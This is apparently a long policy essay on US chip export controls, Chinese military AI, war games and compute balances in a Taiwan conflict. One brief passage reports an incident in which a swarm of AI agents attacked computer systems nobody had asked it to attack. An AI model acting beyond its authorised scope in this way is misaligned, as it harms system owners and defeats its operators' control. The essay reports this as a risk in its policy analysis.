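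China would face similar problems in Taiwan's cities, where military sites stand close to homes, and it has less experience using such software in combat. It might accept more civilian deaths than the United States would, but mass casualties could stiffen Taiwan's resistance and bring other countries into the war.

The Iran war also showed that a military can find targets faster than factories can replace the weapons used to hit them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) reports that the war severely depleted American stocks of air-defence interceptors and precision-guided weapons, and that rebuilding them will take years. China may be better able to replace its weapons. A Washington defence consultancy found in December that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past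 Pentagon's, new report says* (2026).

### Why ships are harder to hit

Iran is a poor guide to a naval war against the United States. American forces had watched Iran for decades and could fly over much of it. China would be looking for moving ships across a huge area of ocean while a strong opponent jammed its sensors and attacked its satellites.

Striking quickly matters much more against a ship than against a building. Suppose a satellite photographs an aircraft carrier travelling at 30 knots, or about 56 kilometres an hour. China then needs an hour to process the image, confirm the target and approve the attack, and the missile flies for 20 minutes. By then the carrier could be anywhere within 74 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. If AI cut the hour to ten minutes, the circle would shrink to about 2,400 square kilometres, and the missile's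 own sensor would have a far better chance of finding the ship. The gain would be much smaller if officers still took most of that hour to approve the attack.

China has weaknesses here, according to *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study by Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026). The study is based partly on interviews with military personnel from six places, including Taiwan, Japan and the United States, who have dealt with the PLA directly. It concludes that the PLA could struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not planned in advance, and would probably have trouble running joint operations in a major war.

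Submarine warfare has been described as a major weakness of the Chinese navy, although it is improving. AI can help to pick out a submarine from the noise in a sonar recording, but China first needs sensors in the right water and enough recordings of American submarines to train on. More Ascend chips would not provide either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's efforts to narrow the American lead in undersea warfare.

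Jones and colleagues want the United States to attack the PLA's networks early in a war, using cyber, space, electronic and other weapons, to create confusion between commanders and political commissars. These attacks would also cut China's data centres off from the units that need them. A swarm that recognizes targets on board could keep fighting, but a headquarters that relied on a remote language model would lose access to it.

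China is preparing to do the same to the United States. In 2025 the US-China commission described an AI-enabled Chinese system for jamming American radar, according to Fox News (2025). AI could help such a system recognize an unfamiliar radar signal and select a way to jam it in a fraction of a second. This is one military use that suits small chips, because the processor has to sit beside the antenna.

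### How Taiwan and the United States plan to use drones

Cheap AI may help the defenders more than the attackers in an invasion. A landing fleet has to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and then stop near a beach or port to unload. A drone can recognize large ships on a predictable route much more easily than a truck hidden in a town.

American commanders have talked since 2024 of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of unmanned weapons. In August 2026 Taiwan's legislature passed a six-year budget of NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion), or about US$1.2 billion a year, to buy and develop unmanned systems (Ha, 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026*). Half of the six-year budget would buy about 180,000 attack drones at an assumed US$20,000 each. The real number will be lower because larger drones and boats cost much more.

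In December 2025, Taiwan's navy asked for bids for up to 1,500 drone boats that can travel 44 kilometres, share intelligence, attack in swarms and resist jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *China & Taiwan Update, December 19, 2025* (2025) compares the plan to Ukraine's use of drone boats against the Russian navy in the Black Sea. Boats with that range could defend roughly the last third of the crossing, which a landing ship moving at 15 knots would cover in about an hour and a half. The boats would therefore have to be ready when the fleet arrived, even after days of Chinese strikes on their bases.

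The comparison with Ukraine has limits. China's navy is far larger than Russia's Black Sea Fleet, and Chinese aircraft would operate close to home. Drone boats are also less useful against a blockade, because China could stop merchant ships well over 44 kilometres from the coast.

Taiwan should have enough chips for these weapons at the start of a war, since it makes most of the world's best ones. But it may have trouble building enough drones, storing them where Chinese missiles cannot reach, and training people to use them under fire.

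The Council on Foreign Relations' study group recommends the same kind of weapon for the United States. It uses the term "precise mass" for cheap drones, sensors and related technology that a military can build quickly and accept losing. The group thinks American forces no longer have enough weapons to deter an attack on Taiwan, and that submarines, fighter jets and expensive missiles alone cannot fill the gap within two years. It wants Washington to start spending money that Congress has already approved on cheap anti-ship and anti-air weapons now, and to settle for ones that are good enough.

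The study group may be too pessimistic about deterrence, since American intelligence agencies see no current Chinese plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. Its point about production is stronger, because even drones with excellent recognition software can't help Taiwan if they haven't been delivered when a war starts.

### What decides the war games

The best-known public war games of an invasion come from *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), a CSIS study by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham (also a co-author of *Peace Disease*). They simulated a 2026 invasion 24 times. In most games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, but American and Japanese forces lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and Taiwan's economy was left in ruins.

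The outcome depended mainly on a few physical conditions. Taiwan's soldiers had to hold their ground, and American forces had to join the fight directly and early, with access to bases in Japan and enough long-range missiles to hit the Chinese fleet from outside its defences. The United States used up its best long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. China's main difficulty was keeping enough landing ships afloat to supply the troops already ashore.

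China has been working to overcome that difficulty. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2025) points to new amphibious assault ships and mobile piers, which would let China unload heavy equipment without capturing a port. Taiwan's defence ministry put more emphasis on joint landing capabilities in its 2026 report on the PLA than it had a year earlier, according to an analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *New report shows PLA prioritizing joint island-landing capabilities* (2026).

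*Lights Out?* (2025), another CSIS report by the same three authors, describes 26 war games of a blockade of Taiwan. Energy was Taiwan's weakest point, and natural gas ran out first. The outcome depended heavily on whether merchant ships kept sailing and whether the United States escorted them.

AI could change these results by making each missile more effective. In the earlier example, better coordination raised the number of ships hit by ten missiles from 0.97 to 1.66, which is like having 70 percent more missiles. That gain is close to the best case, because even without AI, commanders would rarely waste all ten on one ship. Both sides could also gain this advantage, and in an invasion China has more ships exposed.

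War games cannot prove much about AI, since their designers have to guess how often weapons hit and how quickly each side finds its targets. The results could look quite different if Chinese AI found American ships far more reliably than the designers assumed. This is the assumption to watch, though the PLA's difficulty with moving targets makes such an improvement unlikely in the next year or two.

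### Do the chip controls come too late for 2027?

Jennifer Kavanagh, director of military analysis at Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argued in December 2024 that new American chip controls would not stop weapons already on track for 2027. She said the controls' main target was "probably capabilities that would be ready in 2035" (*China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say*, Defense Priorities, 2024).

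This looks right for the weapons themselves. A missile, ship or drone that PLA units can use at the end of 2027 is already in production or late testing, and its chips are small or old enough for China to make. China showed the Atlas launch truck in 2024, and two years later the truck's maker still described the field as moving beyond small demonstrations. A swarm that exists only as a design today probably won't reach many units by 2027.

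The argument is weaker for software, which can change in months. The PLA gives many of its AI suppliers three to six months to deliver, and it can download a new open-weight model on the day a company releases it. So in late 2027 the PLA could be using models that do not exist yet. If Chinese models still trailed American ones by six or seven months, they would be about as good as the best American models from spring 2027.

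Chip controls can therefore affect a war in 2027 by making the PLA's newest models somewhat worse than they would otherwise be. The Institute for the Study of War judges in its *China & Taiwan Update, August 25, 2026* (2026) that the controls have held back China's AI development. Weaker models would mainly affect cyber operations and advice to commanders, with little effect on missile strikes on airfields or a blockade.

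The effect of chip export controls on a war in the 2030s depends on whether they last. A military system that enters service in 2035 might need years of AI-assisted design and large-scale simulation, and both can use as many chips as China can get. But China should be making many more chips by then, especially if Chinese EUV machines reach volume production in the early 2030s. The controls would have little effect on a war in 2027, and they could become much less effective before 2035 unless the United States keeps tightening them on machines and memory as well as on finished chips.

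### Different dangers for Taiwan and the United States

Taiwan is in danger with or without Chinese AI. It lies within range of hundreds of missiles and depends on imported fuel, and China could start a blockade or invasion with little warning. AI on 7-nanometre-class chips would add to that danger, mainly by helping drones hunt for mobile launchers and by overloading Taiwan's air defences. Chip controls cannot prevent this, because drones need little computing power.

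The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes Chinese drone operations against Taiwan and tests of ways to mislead observers. Taiwan's recognition software will have to tell real attacks from decoys, and a mistake could lead Taiwan to waste an interceptor or lose a launcher.

For the United States, the immediate danger is to its forces in the western Pacific. China's DF-26 missile can hit aircraft carriers and land bases. The Pentagon has also revealed that the DF-27, which has a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, has an anti-ship role (Erickson 2025, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*). At its longest range it could reach Hawaii, Alaska and part of the continental United States. A longer range gives China more sea to search, so better AI would help long-range missiles like the DF-27 most, provided that China has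 enough satellites and aircraft to supply the data.

Networks on the American mainland are also exposed to attack. The US-China commission reported in November that Chinese hackers had continued to target critical American infrastructure. In a war over Taiwan, they could try to delay the ships and aircraft carrying reinforcements across the Pacific. Chip controls give more protection against hacking than against drones, because a better model helps hackers much more than it helps drones.

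## Does the larger American supply of computing power cancel the threat?

America's larger supply of computing power helps when the two countries' AI systems work against each other, for example when one side searches software for flaws and the other tries to fix them first. It does little against a weapon that needs only a small, fixed amount of computing power. People therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same figures, depending on whether they compare China's computing power with America's or with what a particular attack requires.

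### Ratio and threshold

China's output of computing power shrinks every year relative to America's, but it is still growing in absolute terms. In the high case of McGuire's forecast, Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Over the same period, the number of chips Huawei makes each year grows fivefold. At the conversion rates for the Ascend 910C and 950, its yearly output more than triples, from about 610,000 H100-equivalents to about 2 million.

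Whether China has enough computing power for a military task depends on its own supply and the needs of that task, however many chips Nvidia makes. A force with 100,000 target-recognizing drones, satellite and radar analysis, headquarters systems and 100,000 hacking agents running on small models needs about 10,400 H100-equivalents. That is 1.7 percent of Huawei's 2025 output in McGuire's high case and 0.5 percent of its 2027 output.

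The larger American supply of computing power matters only where more of it would undo the harm. American data centres can run agents that find a flaw in a power company's software before Chinese agents do, but they cannot stop a Chinese drone from recognizing a missile launcher in Taiwan.

| Chinese use of AI | What a larger American supply does about it | Better measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that recognize targets | Almost nothing; defenders must jam them or shoot them down | Threshold |
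| Finding warships in satellite images | Little; ships rely on movement, decoys and jamming | Threshold |
| Attacks on computer networks | Lets defenders find and fix more flaws first | Both |
| Weapons design and AI research | Lets the United States test more ideas in the same time | Ratio |

### The case for keeping China short of chips

McGuire sees Huawei's small share as "evidence that the controls are working". He thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, so the American lead depends on computing power alone. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much computing power as Nvidia.

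Dario Amodei of Anthropic has the best-known account of why the American lead in computing power should matter to armed forces. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, he predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected that building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and that several American companies would have those chips. If China got them too, he wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and both countries would advance very rapidly in science and technology. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time.

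Amodei thought that if both countries had powerful AI, China might come out ahead, because it could put more of its talent, money and attention into military uses and has a huge industrial base. If only the United States and its allies had it, a short American lead might become a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI. He did not think smuggling would defeat the export controls. He wrote that a billion dollars' worth of chips can be hidden but a hundred billion dollars' worth is hard to hide, and he doubted that the controls were ever meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips.

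Amodei makes stronger claims in his later essays. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He suggests that a country even three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. In September he wrote that a Chinese lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

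Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes that last passage and objects that Amodei asserts the link instead of demonstrating it. Even with a better model, somebody still has to design the drones, find the minerals, build the factories, train the units and move the equipment to the war. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capability the lead is in, how large it is, and whether the other side can counter it. These are fair questions, and the answers differ a good deal between cyber operations and drones. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would gain commercially from the controls Amodei recommends.

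By December 2026 events had not matched either of Amodei's two worlds. China did get millions of chips' worth of computing power, 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 by ChinaTalk's count, but many companies share it and more than a third is in rented data centres abroad. American models lead by only six or seven months. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is still possible if Washington stops smuggling, offshore renting and distillation.

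### Enough for one laboratory

In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at CSIS, estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. He argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough of its chips for one laboratory to match the best American models, not how many chips each country has. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country does not need as many warheads as its rival.

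Harithas thought China could already match a training run on 100,000 GPUs, the scale of xAI's cluster in Memphis, and possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. China would combine smuggled chips, the weakened chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Huawei's own. He also expected China to hide what it builds, perhaps by putting data centres at sites that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, so the United States might learn of a major advance one or two years late.

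Huawei's Horinger site, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, shows that China can build at roughly this scale. But Epoch AI measured the site from satellite images of its cooling equipment, which is a reason to doubt that such sites would stay hidden. There is no sign that Beijing has taken chips from its big internet companies to give one laboratory several hundred thousand, and those companies need most of their chips to serve users. Chips of different makes also run at different speeds and on different software, so a mixed collection of 300,000 would be much less useful in one training run than 300,000 identical ones.

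A small nuclear arsenal deters because the other side has no reliable defence, and building more warheads does not give it one. It is also roughly true that more American computing power does not provide a reliable defence against cheap drones. The nuclear comparison fits AI models less well, because a stronger model can help defend against a weaker one.

Harithas acknowledges a limit to his argument. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs, and he cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. He argues that China could not reach that number with a patchwork of chips from different sources. He thinks export controls are meant to raise the cost of taking part until improvised solutions fail.

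The minimum seems to have risen more slowly than Harithas expected, at least for the final training run. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. About 43,000 H100s running at 30 percent of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, and a million could perform 23 times as many. So China still has ample computing power for final runs on the scale of most Claude models, and it has not yet reached the limit he described.

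This helps China less than it seems to, because experiments may use far more computing power than the final training run, and Anthropic needed a great many experiments to find its more efficient methods. A laboratory with enough chips for one good run but few for experiments would probably produce a weaker model.

### How many months does computing power buy?

The American advantage in computing power matters less than its size suggests because each step up in AI capability requires multiplying computing power, not adding a fixed amount. The Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-fold American advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, ChinaTalk reports, or a little over three months for each doubling. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rule more generous to the United States, in which ten times as much computing power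 gives a lead of one to two years.

If those rates hold at higher ratios, they give these leads:

| American advantage in computing power | Lead at the Institute for Progress's rate | Lead at Astral Codex Ten's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 14 to 29 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 24 to 48 months |
| Advantage needed for a three-year lead | about 2,200 times | about 30 to 1,000 times |

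Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will produce a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese memory. That figure compares one year's production, and China's whole stock of chips would not fall that far behind so soon. Even with a hundredfold advantage, the lead in the first column is under two years, short of the three in Amodei's picture of swordsmen and Marines. Whether a three-year lead is possible depends on which conversion rate is right, and nobody has enough evidence to settle that.

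All of these figures also leave out copying, which seems to have roughly halved the lead so far.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead could grow much faster if the country with the best models used them to build the next ones. This began to happen in 2026. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

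According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the plausible range for the acceleration is about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI working on AI research probably accounts for most of the gain. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but outsiders cannot check that conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

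Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measurements, Claude has led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work since August and takes some part in more than 90 percent of it. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say by how much. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people.

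Doubling the pace of AI progress would matter a great deal if only one side did it. For example, a Chinese developer might start seven months behind. If American progress then ran at twice its old pace for a year and Chinese progress did not speed up, the United States would make two years' worth of progress while China made one. The Chinese developer would then need 19 months to reach the level the Americans were at by the end of that year.

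The gap between released models has not widened in this way. In November 2026 it was close to its long-run average of seven months. Chinese developers may be speeding up too, partly by using American models for their own research, which Anthropic says they do. The strongest American models may also be unreleased. METR's estimate counts internal models, and the acceleration is harder to see without them. It seems too early to say which explanation is right. But even if the gap stayed at seven months, it would represent twice as much progress.

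Computing power matters for more than training. Anthropic argues that a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more efficient methods, which then let it get more from every chip. Models that do research will strengthen this effect, since they also need chips to run on. If the argument is right, the ratio of American to Chinese supply will affect the lead more than one would expect from the figures in the table.

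There is much less evidence that faster AI research leads to military advantage. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Stronger models could help to design missiles or find better ways to detect submarines, but a missile still needs test flights and a production line. China could benefit too, if its models became good enough to raise chip yields at SMIC or CXMT.

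The United States may also give up part of its lead for safety. Amodei wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, but by no more than the American companies' lead. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is about a fifth of a lead of six and a half months. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor.

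American companies could lose control of their own AI systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei treats the same technology as a tool the state can reliably control when he writes about China. A model that its owner cannot control may not be a useful military asset, even if it is more capable than rival models.

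### AI that finds software flaws

The clearest link between a better model and a security advantage is in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. That month the developers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun".

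Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. Instead, American companies had time to repair their software before any Chinese model could find the same flaws. The value of the lead therefore depends on how much they repair before it ends. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours expected China to have an equally good model within months.

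Some systems are repaired much faster than others. A browser updates itself, and most users have a repaired version within days. The control equipment in a port or power station may go years without an update, because operators are reluctant to shut it down. A Chinese model that arrives eight months after an American one can still find the flaws left in that equipment, which is among the targets China would most want to attack in a war over Taiwan.

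In cyber operations, both the ratio of American to Chinese computing power and the minimum amount China needs matter. More and better American agents can greatly reduce the number of flaws that Chinese agents find first. But they cannot protect a system whose owner does not install the repair, and China needs only modest computing power to search such a system for flaws.

### How quickly armed forces adopt what exists

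A laboratory lead in AI does not help soldiers until the technology reaches their units. Anthropic thinks this will happen fast, and writes that a government could field a new capability in targeting or swarm coordination "in weeks, not years". That is plausible when the new model goes into a system already in service, but building the system takes much longer. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017, and the software that grew out of it did not help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day until 2026.

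The side with the better model can therefore still field it later. The time between the two sides' fielding of equally good models is:

military lead = model lead + China's adoption time − American adoption time

If American models are seven months ahead, but the American military takes 18 months to put a new model into service and the PLA takes nine, the PLA would have an equally good model in service two months before the American military. These adoption times are invented, since neither military publishes real ones. The PLA's contract deadlines of three to six months are for prototypes, so they are weak evidence of when a whole force gets a working tool.

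Astral Codex Ten thinks China has planned around the larger American supply of computing power. In its view, China expects its models to be one or two years behind for a decade while it improves its chips, and hopes to win by putting weaker AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described China's national programmes to build AI into manufacturing, research and government services. Anthropic accepts that faster adoption in China's economy and security services could outweigh an "intelligence deficit".

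The PLA's poor links between services and weak testing make quick adoption harder than the plan implies, and its drone swarms are still mostly demonstrations. The plan also depends on fairly steady progress in AI. If models improved twice as fast as before, a one-year lag would mean twice as large a gap in capability, and quick adoption might not make up for it.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, treats the frontier, worldwide sales and adoption as separate races in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He wants to use chip controls in all three, because running AI across an army or an economy also takes computing power. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. It is controllable because Washington can restrict chip sales,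 whereas it cannot decide how well the PLA trains its officers.

### A lead lasts only until someone copies it

Computing power gives the United States a lead only if Chinese companies have to repeat the work American companies have done. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American models closely. It lists distillation, cheaper training data, stolen secrets, published research and word of mouth as ways to follow them.

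American officials treat this copying as a security problem. By May 2026 the White House had issued a memo on distillation, according to Anthropic. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry replied that many AI companies use distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

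Stealing a model's weights would be worse than distillation, because the thief would get the finished model rather than an imitation, without needing the computing power used to train it. American companies do not publish the size of their best models, but a file as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3, about 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second.

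With good software, 100,000 agents using a stolen model of that size would need only about 1.5 percent of Huawei's 2026 output. The United States has more computing power, but after a theft China would need only enough to run the model, and it already has that much. Anthropic said it delayed training its next model partly to protect the weights better, and that no security incident had prompted the decision.

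China's AI progress depends partly on copying American companies. ChinaTalk concludes that if those companies slowed down, China would slow somewhat too, so the American lead would shrink less than many people expect. A stolen model would also go out of date, and faster if AI research keeps accelerating, so the thief would have to break in again within months. Even if both countries had identical models, the United States could run far more copies at once. This would help it search its own software for flaws, but it wouldn't help it stop a drone that carries its own recognition software.

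## Do the chip limits make an attack on Taiwan more likely, and who gains if its factories stop?

If a war stopped Taiwan's chip factories, the United States would lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while China could go on making its own. But the chips already in American data centres would probably keep the United States ahead for at least three years. American export controls may give Beijing another reason to attack Taiwan, but probably a much weaker one than its political reasons.

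### How much of the American supply would have to survive?

Taiwan has over 90 percent of the world's capacity for making advanced chips, according to Patel, Lee and Koch's *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (2025). Huawei's newest chips use logic from factories on the Chinese mainland, so a shutdown in Taiwan would not directly stop them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to make 23 million:

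0.88 million ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8 percent

Nvidia would therefore match Huawei's yearly output if about 4 percent of Nvidia's supply survived. The share falls to about 2 percent if the comparison includes only the roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents that China makes with its own logic and memory.

Google's chips would lower it further. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped enough of them in the third quarter of 2026 to equal 2 million H100s. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. However, TSMC makes most of those chips in Taiwan too.

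Based on Epoch AI's forecasts, the break-even share should fall to about 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory chips. It could rise again by 2030 if Huawei's output grows as fast as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario.

### Arizona can make the logic but not the finished chip

TSMC's first factory in Arizona has been making logic for Nvidia's Blackwell chips since October 2025. In mid-2025 the analyst Nobunaga Chai estimated its output at 15,000 wafers a month and expected it to peak at 24,000, according to the technology news site Wccftech. TSMC promises only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month from the whole Arizona site.

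Matching the computing power of Huawei's whole output for 2026 would take about 27,500 Arizona wafers, or less than two months of production at Chai's lower figure. A Blackwell has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each, and a wafer holds about 64 dies of that size. At an illustrative 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 45 percent of them would work, enough for 14 chips. Each Blackwell has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so a wafer yields about 32 H100-equivalents. At its peak the Arizona factory could make logic for about 9 million H100-equivalents a year.

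Epoch AI found a similar pattern across the industry. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic wafers, or roughly 400,000, but over 90 percent of both the high-bandwidth memory and the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of joining logic and memory in one package.

Packaging would be the main problem if Taiwan were lost. Mint's *'No more wafers'* reports that TSMC still does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so even wafers made in Arizona must go to Taiwan. If one packaging wafer holds 14 Blackwells, matching Huawei would take about 2,300 packaging wafers a month. That is a small share of the 65,000 to 75,000 a month TSMC could handle at the end of 2025, but someone outside Taiwan would have to be ready to package them.

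The packaging company Amkor is building a $7 billion plant near TSMC's Arizona site and expects to start production in early 2028, as Jacobs reported in *TSMC produces first Nvidia Blackwell GPU in the US*. TSMC also plans at least two packaging plants there. Until these plants open, Intel is the most likely American substitute, though Nvidia would have to adapt its chips to Intel's packaging and retest them. If Taiwan's factories stopped in 2027, American output of new AI chips might fall close to zero for several months and might take a year or more to exceed Huawei's.

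Memory would be less of a problem, provided that the war did not spread to South Korea, whose companies make most of it.

### Who else could make the logic?

TSMC is expanding quickly in Arizona. It has finished building its second factory there and plans volume production from the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). It should start installing machines in the third factory in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). It has also broken ground on a fifth factory.

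Besides TSMC, only Intel and Samsung make chips at the leading edge. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) estimates that Intel's newest Arizona factory may reach about 40,000 wafers a month. That is more than TSMC's first Arizona factory, but engineers would have to redesign TSMC's customers' chips for Intel's process, which would probably take a year or more. Elon Musk is planning a factory called Terafab with Tesla and SpaceX. He aims for volume production in the second half of 2028 but admits that the date is very uncertain.

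Several things could keep Arizona's output below its capacity in a war:

- Its customers have already booked it. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, relays reports that the reservations extend to the fourth factory. Apple alone expects more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026, so Washington would have to push phone and computer makers aside.
- It depends on Asian suppliers. Most of TSMC's suppliers of raw materials have no plant in Arizona, according to Patel and colleagues. Even a local fault can be costly. An outage at the company that supplies the factory's gases sent impure gas into the production line and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars.
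- It depends on Taiwanese engineers. About 87 percent of TSMC's staff work in Taiwan, and a war could prevent them from travelling or even from answering questions.

These problems mean the United States is still years away from replacing Taiwan's chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, says that less than 2 percent of the cutting-edge chips Americans use were made in America, and that the government wants to reach 40 percent and then 50. The 2 percent figure looks out of date, because 15,000 wafers a month is about 5 percent of the world's advanced output. Matching Huawei, however, would take only a small part of what Arizona can make.

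### The chips already running

A shutdown in Taiwan would not affect chips already installed. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at about 15 percent, though the Federal Reserve has called such data uncertain. A separate count by ChinaTalk put China's share at 14 percent of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

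On those figures, the United States began 2026 with about 15 million. If it gets three-quarters of Nvidia's 2026 output, it will end the year with about 32 million. China began with about 2.8 million and is adding about 0.9 million from Huawei, which makes 3.7 million. But about 1 million of these are in rented data centres abroad, and Chinese companies would almost certainly lose access to them in a war, leaving 2.7 million.

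If the factories stopped at the end of 2026, the United States would have more than ten times as much computing power as China. It could keep training and running AI models, and its armed forces would have far more computing power than they need for drones and satellite images. But it would lose growth in computing power. Nvidia's expected output for 2028 alone is about three times the American stock at the end of 2026.

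### What China's chipmakers would lose

China's own production would suffer too, because its factories still depend on foreign machines and parts. In a 2022 article, SemiAnalysis expected Western governments and Japan to ban all exports of chipmaking tools to China and a captured Taiwan. Japan also supplies specialty chemicals, and American companies supply most chip-design software.

Existing factories could run for a while on stored parts and chemicals, but new ones need complete sets of machines and would be hit sooner. Memory makers are in the worst position because they need many more tools to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. China's chip output would therefore probably stop growing early in a war, even if it did not fall.

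Losing ordinary chips would hurt China's economy more. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, a 2023 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, put China's chip imports at over $400 billion a year. China had aimed to make 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025, but the article put the share at about 16 percent. According to the article, a blockade or invasion would cause a worldwide depression. That would leave the United States and China with less money to spend on AI.

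### The balance after one, three and five years

The table below estimates how much computing power each country would have if Taiwan's factories stopped at the end of 2026 and stayed shut. It rests on these assumptions:

- The United States starts with 30 million H100-equivalents and China with 2.7 million.
- Each year, 10 percent of the chips in use fail or leave service.
- In the slow recovery, American companies get 1 million new H100-equivalents in the first year, 2 million in the second, and so on up to 5 million in the fifth. This is far less than Arizona's logic would allow, because packaging holds it back.
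- If war cuts off its foreign suppliers, China makes 0.5 million a year.
- In the best case for China, its factories keep expanding as if there were no war. They make 0.8 million, 1 million and 4 million in the first three years, then 15 million a year, the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030.

| Computing power in use (million H100-equivalents) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
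|---|---|---|---|
| United States, slow recovery | 28 | 27 | 31 |
| United States, no new AI chips at all | 27 | 22 | 18 |
| China, cut off from foreign suppliers | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| China, expansion continues | 3.2 | 7.5 | 35 |

After three years, the United States still has about three times as much as China, even if it gets no new chips and China's expansion goes perfectly. China overtakes it by the fifth year only if that expansion continues. This is unlikely, because it would require a huge increase in memory production, and a war would cut off many of the imported machines needed. If China made 12 million a year in the last two years, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would have about 29 million after five years, slightly fewer than a slowly recovering United States.

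A stoppage would narrow the gap in new chips much more than the gap in installed ones. In the first year of the slow recovery, the United States would get 1 million new H100-equivalents and China between 0.5 and 0.8 million. That is much closer than in 2026, when Nvidia alone is outproducing Huawei by about 26 to 1. China would be in a much better position relative to the United States than if American growth had continued as expected, but it would still have far less total computing power.

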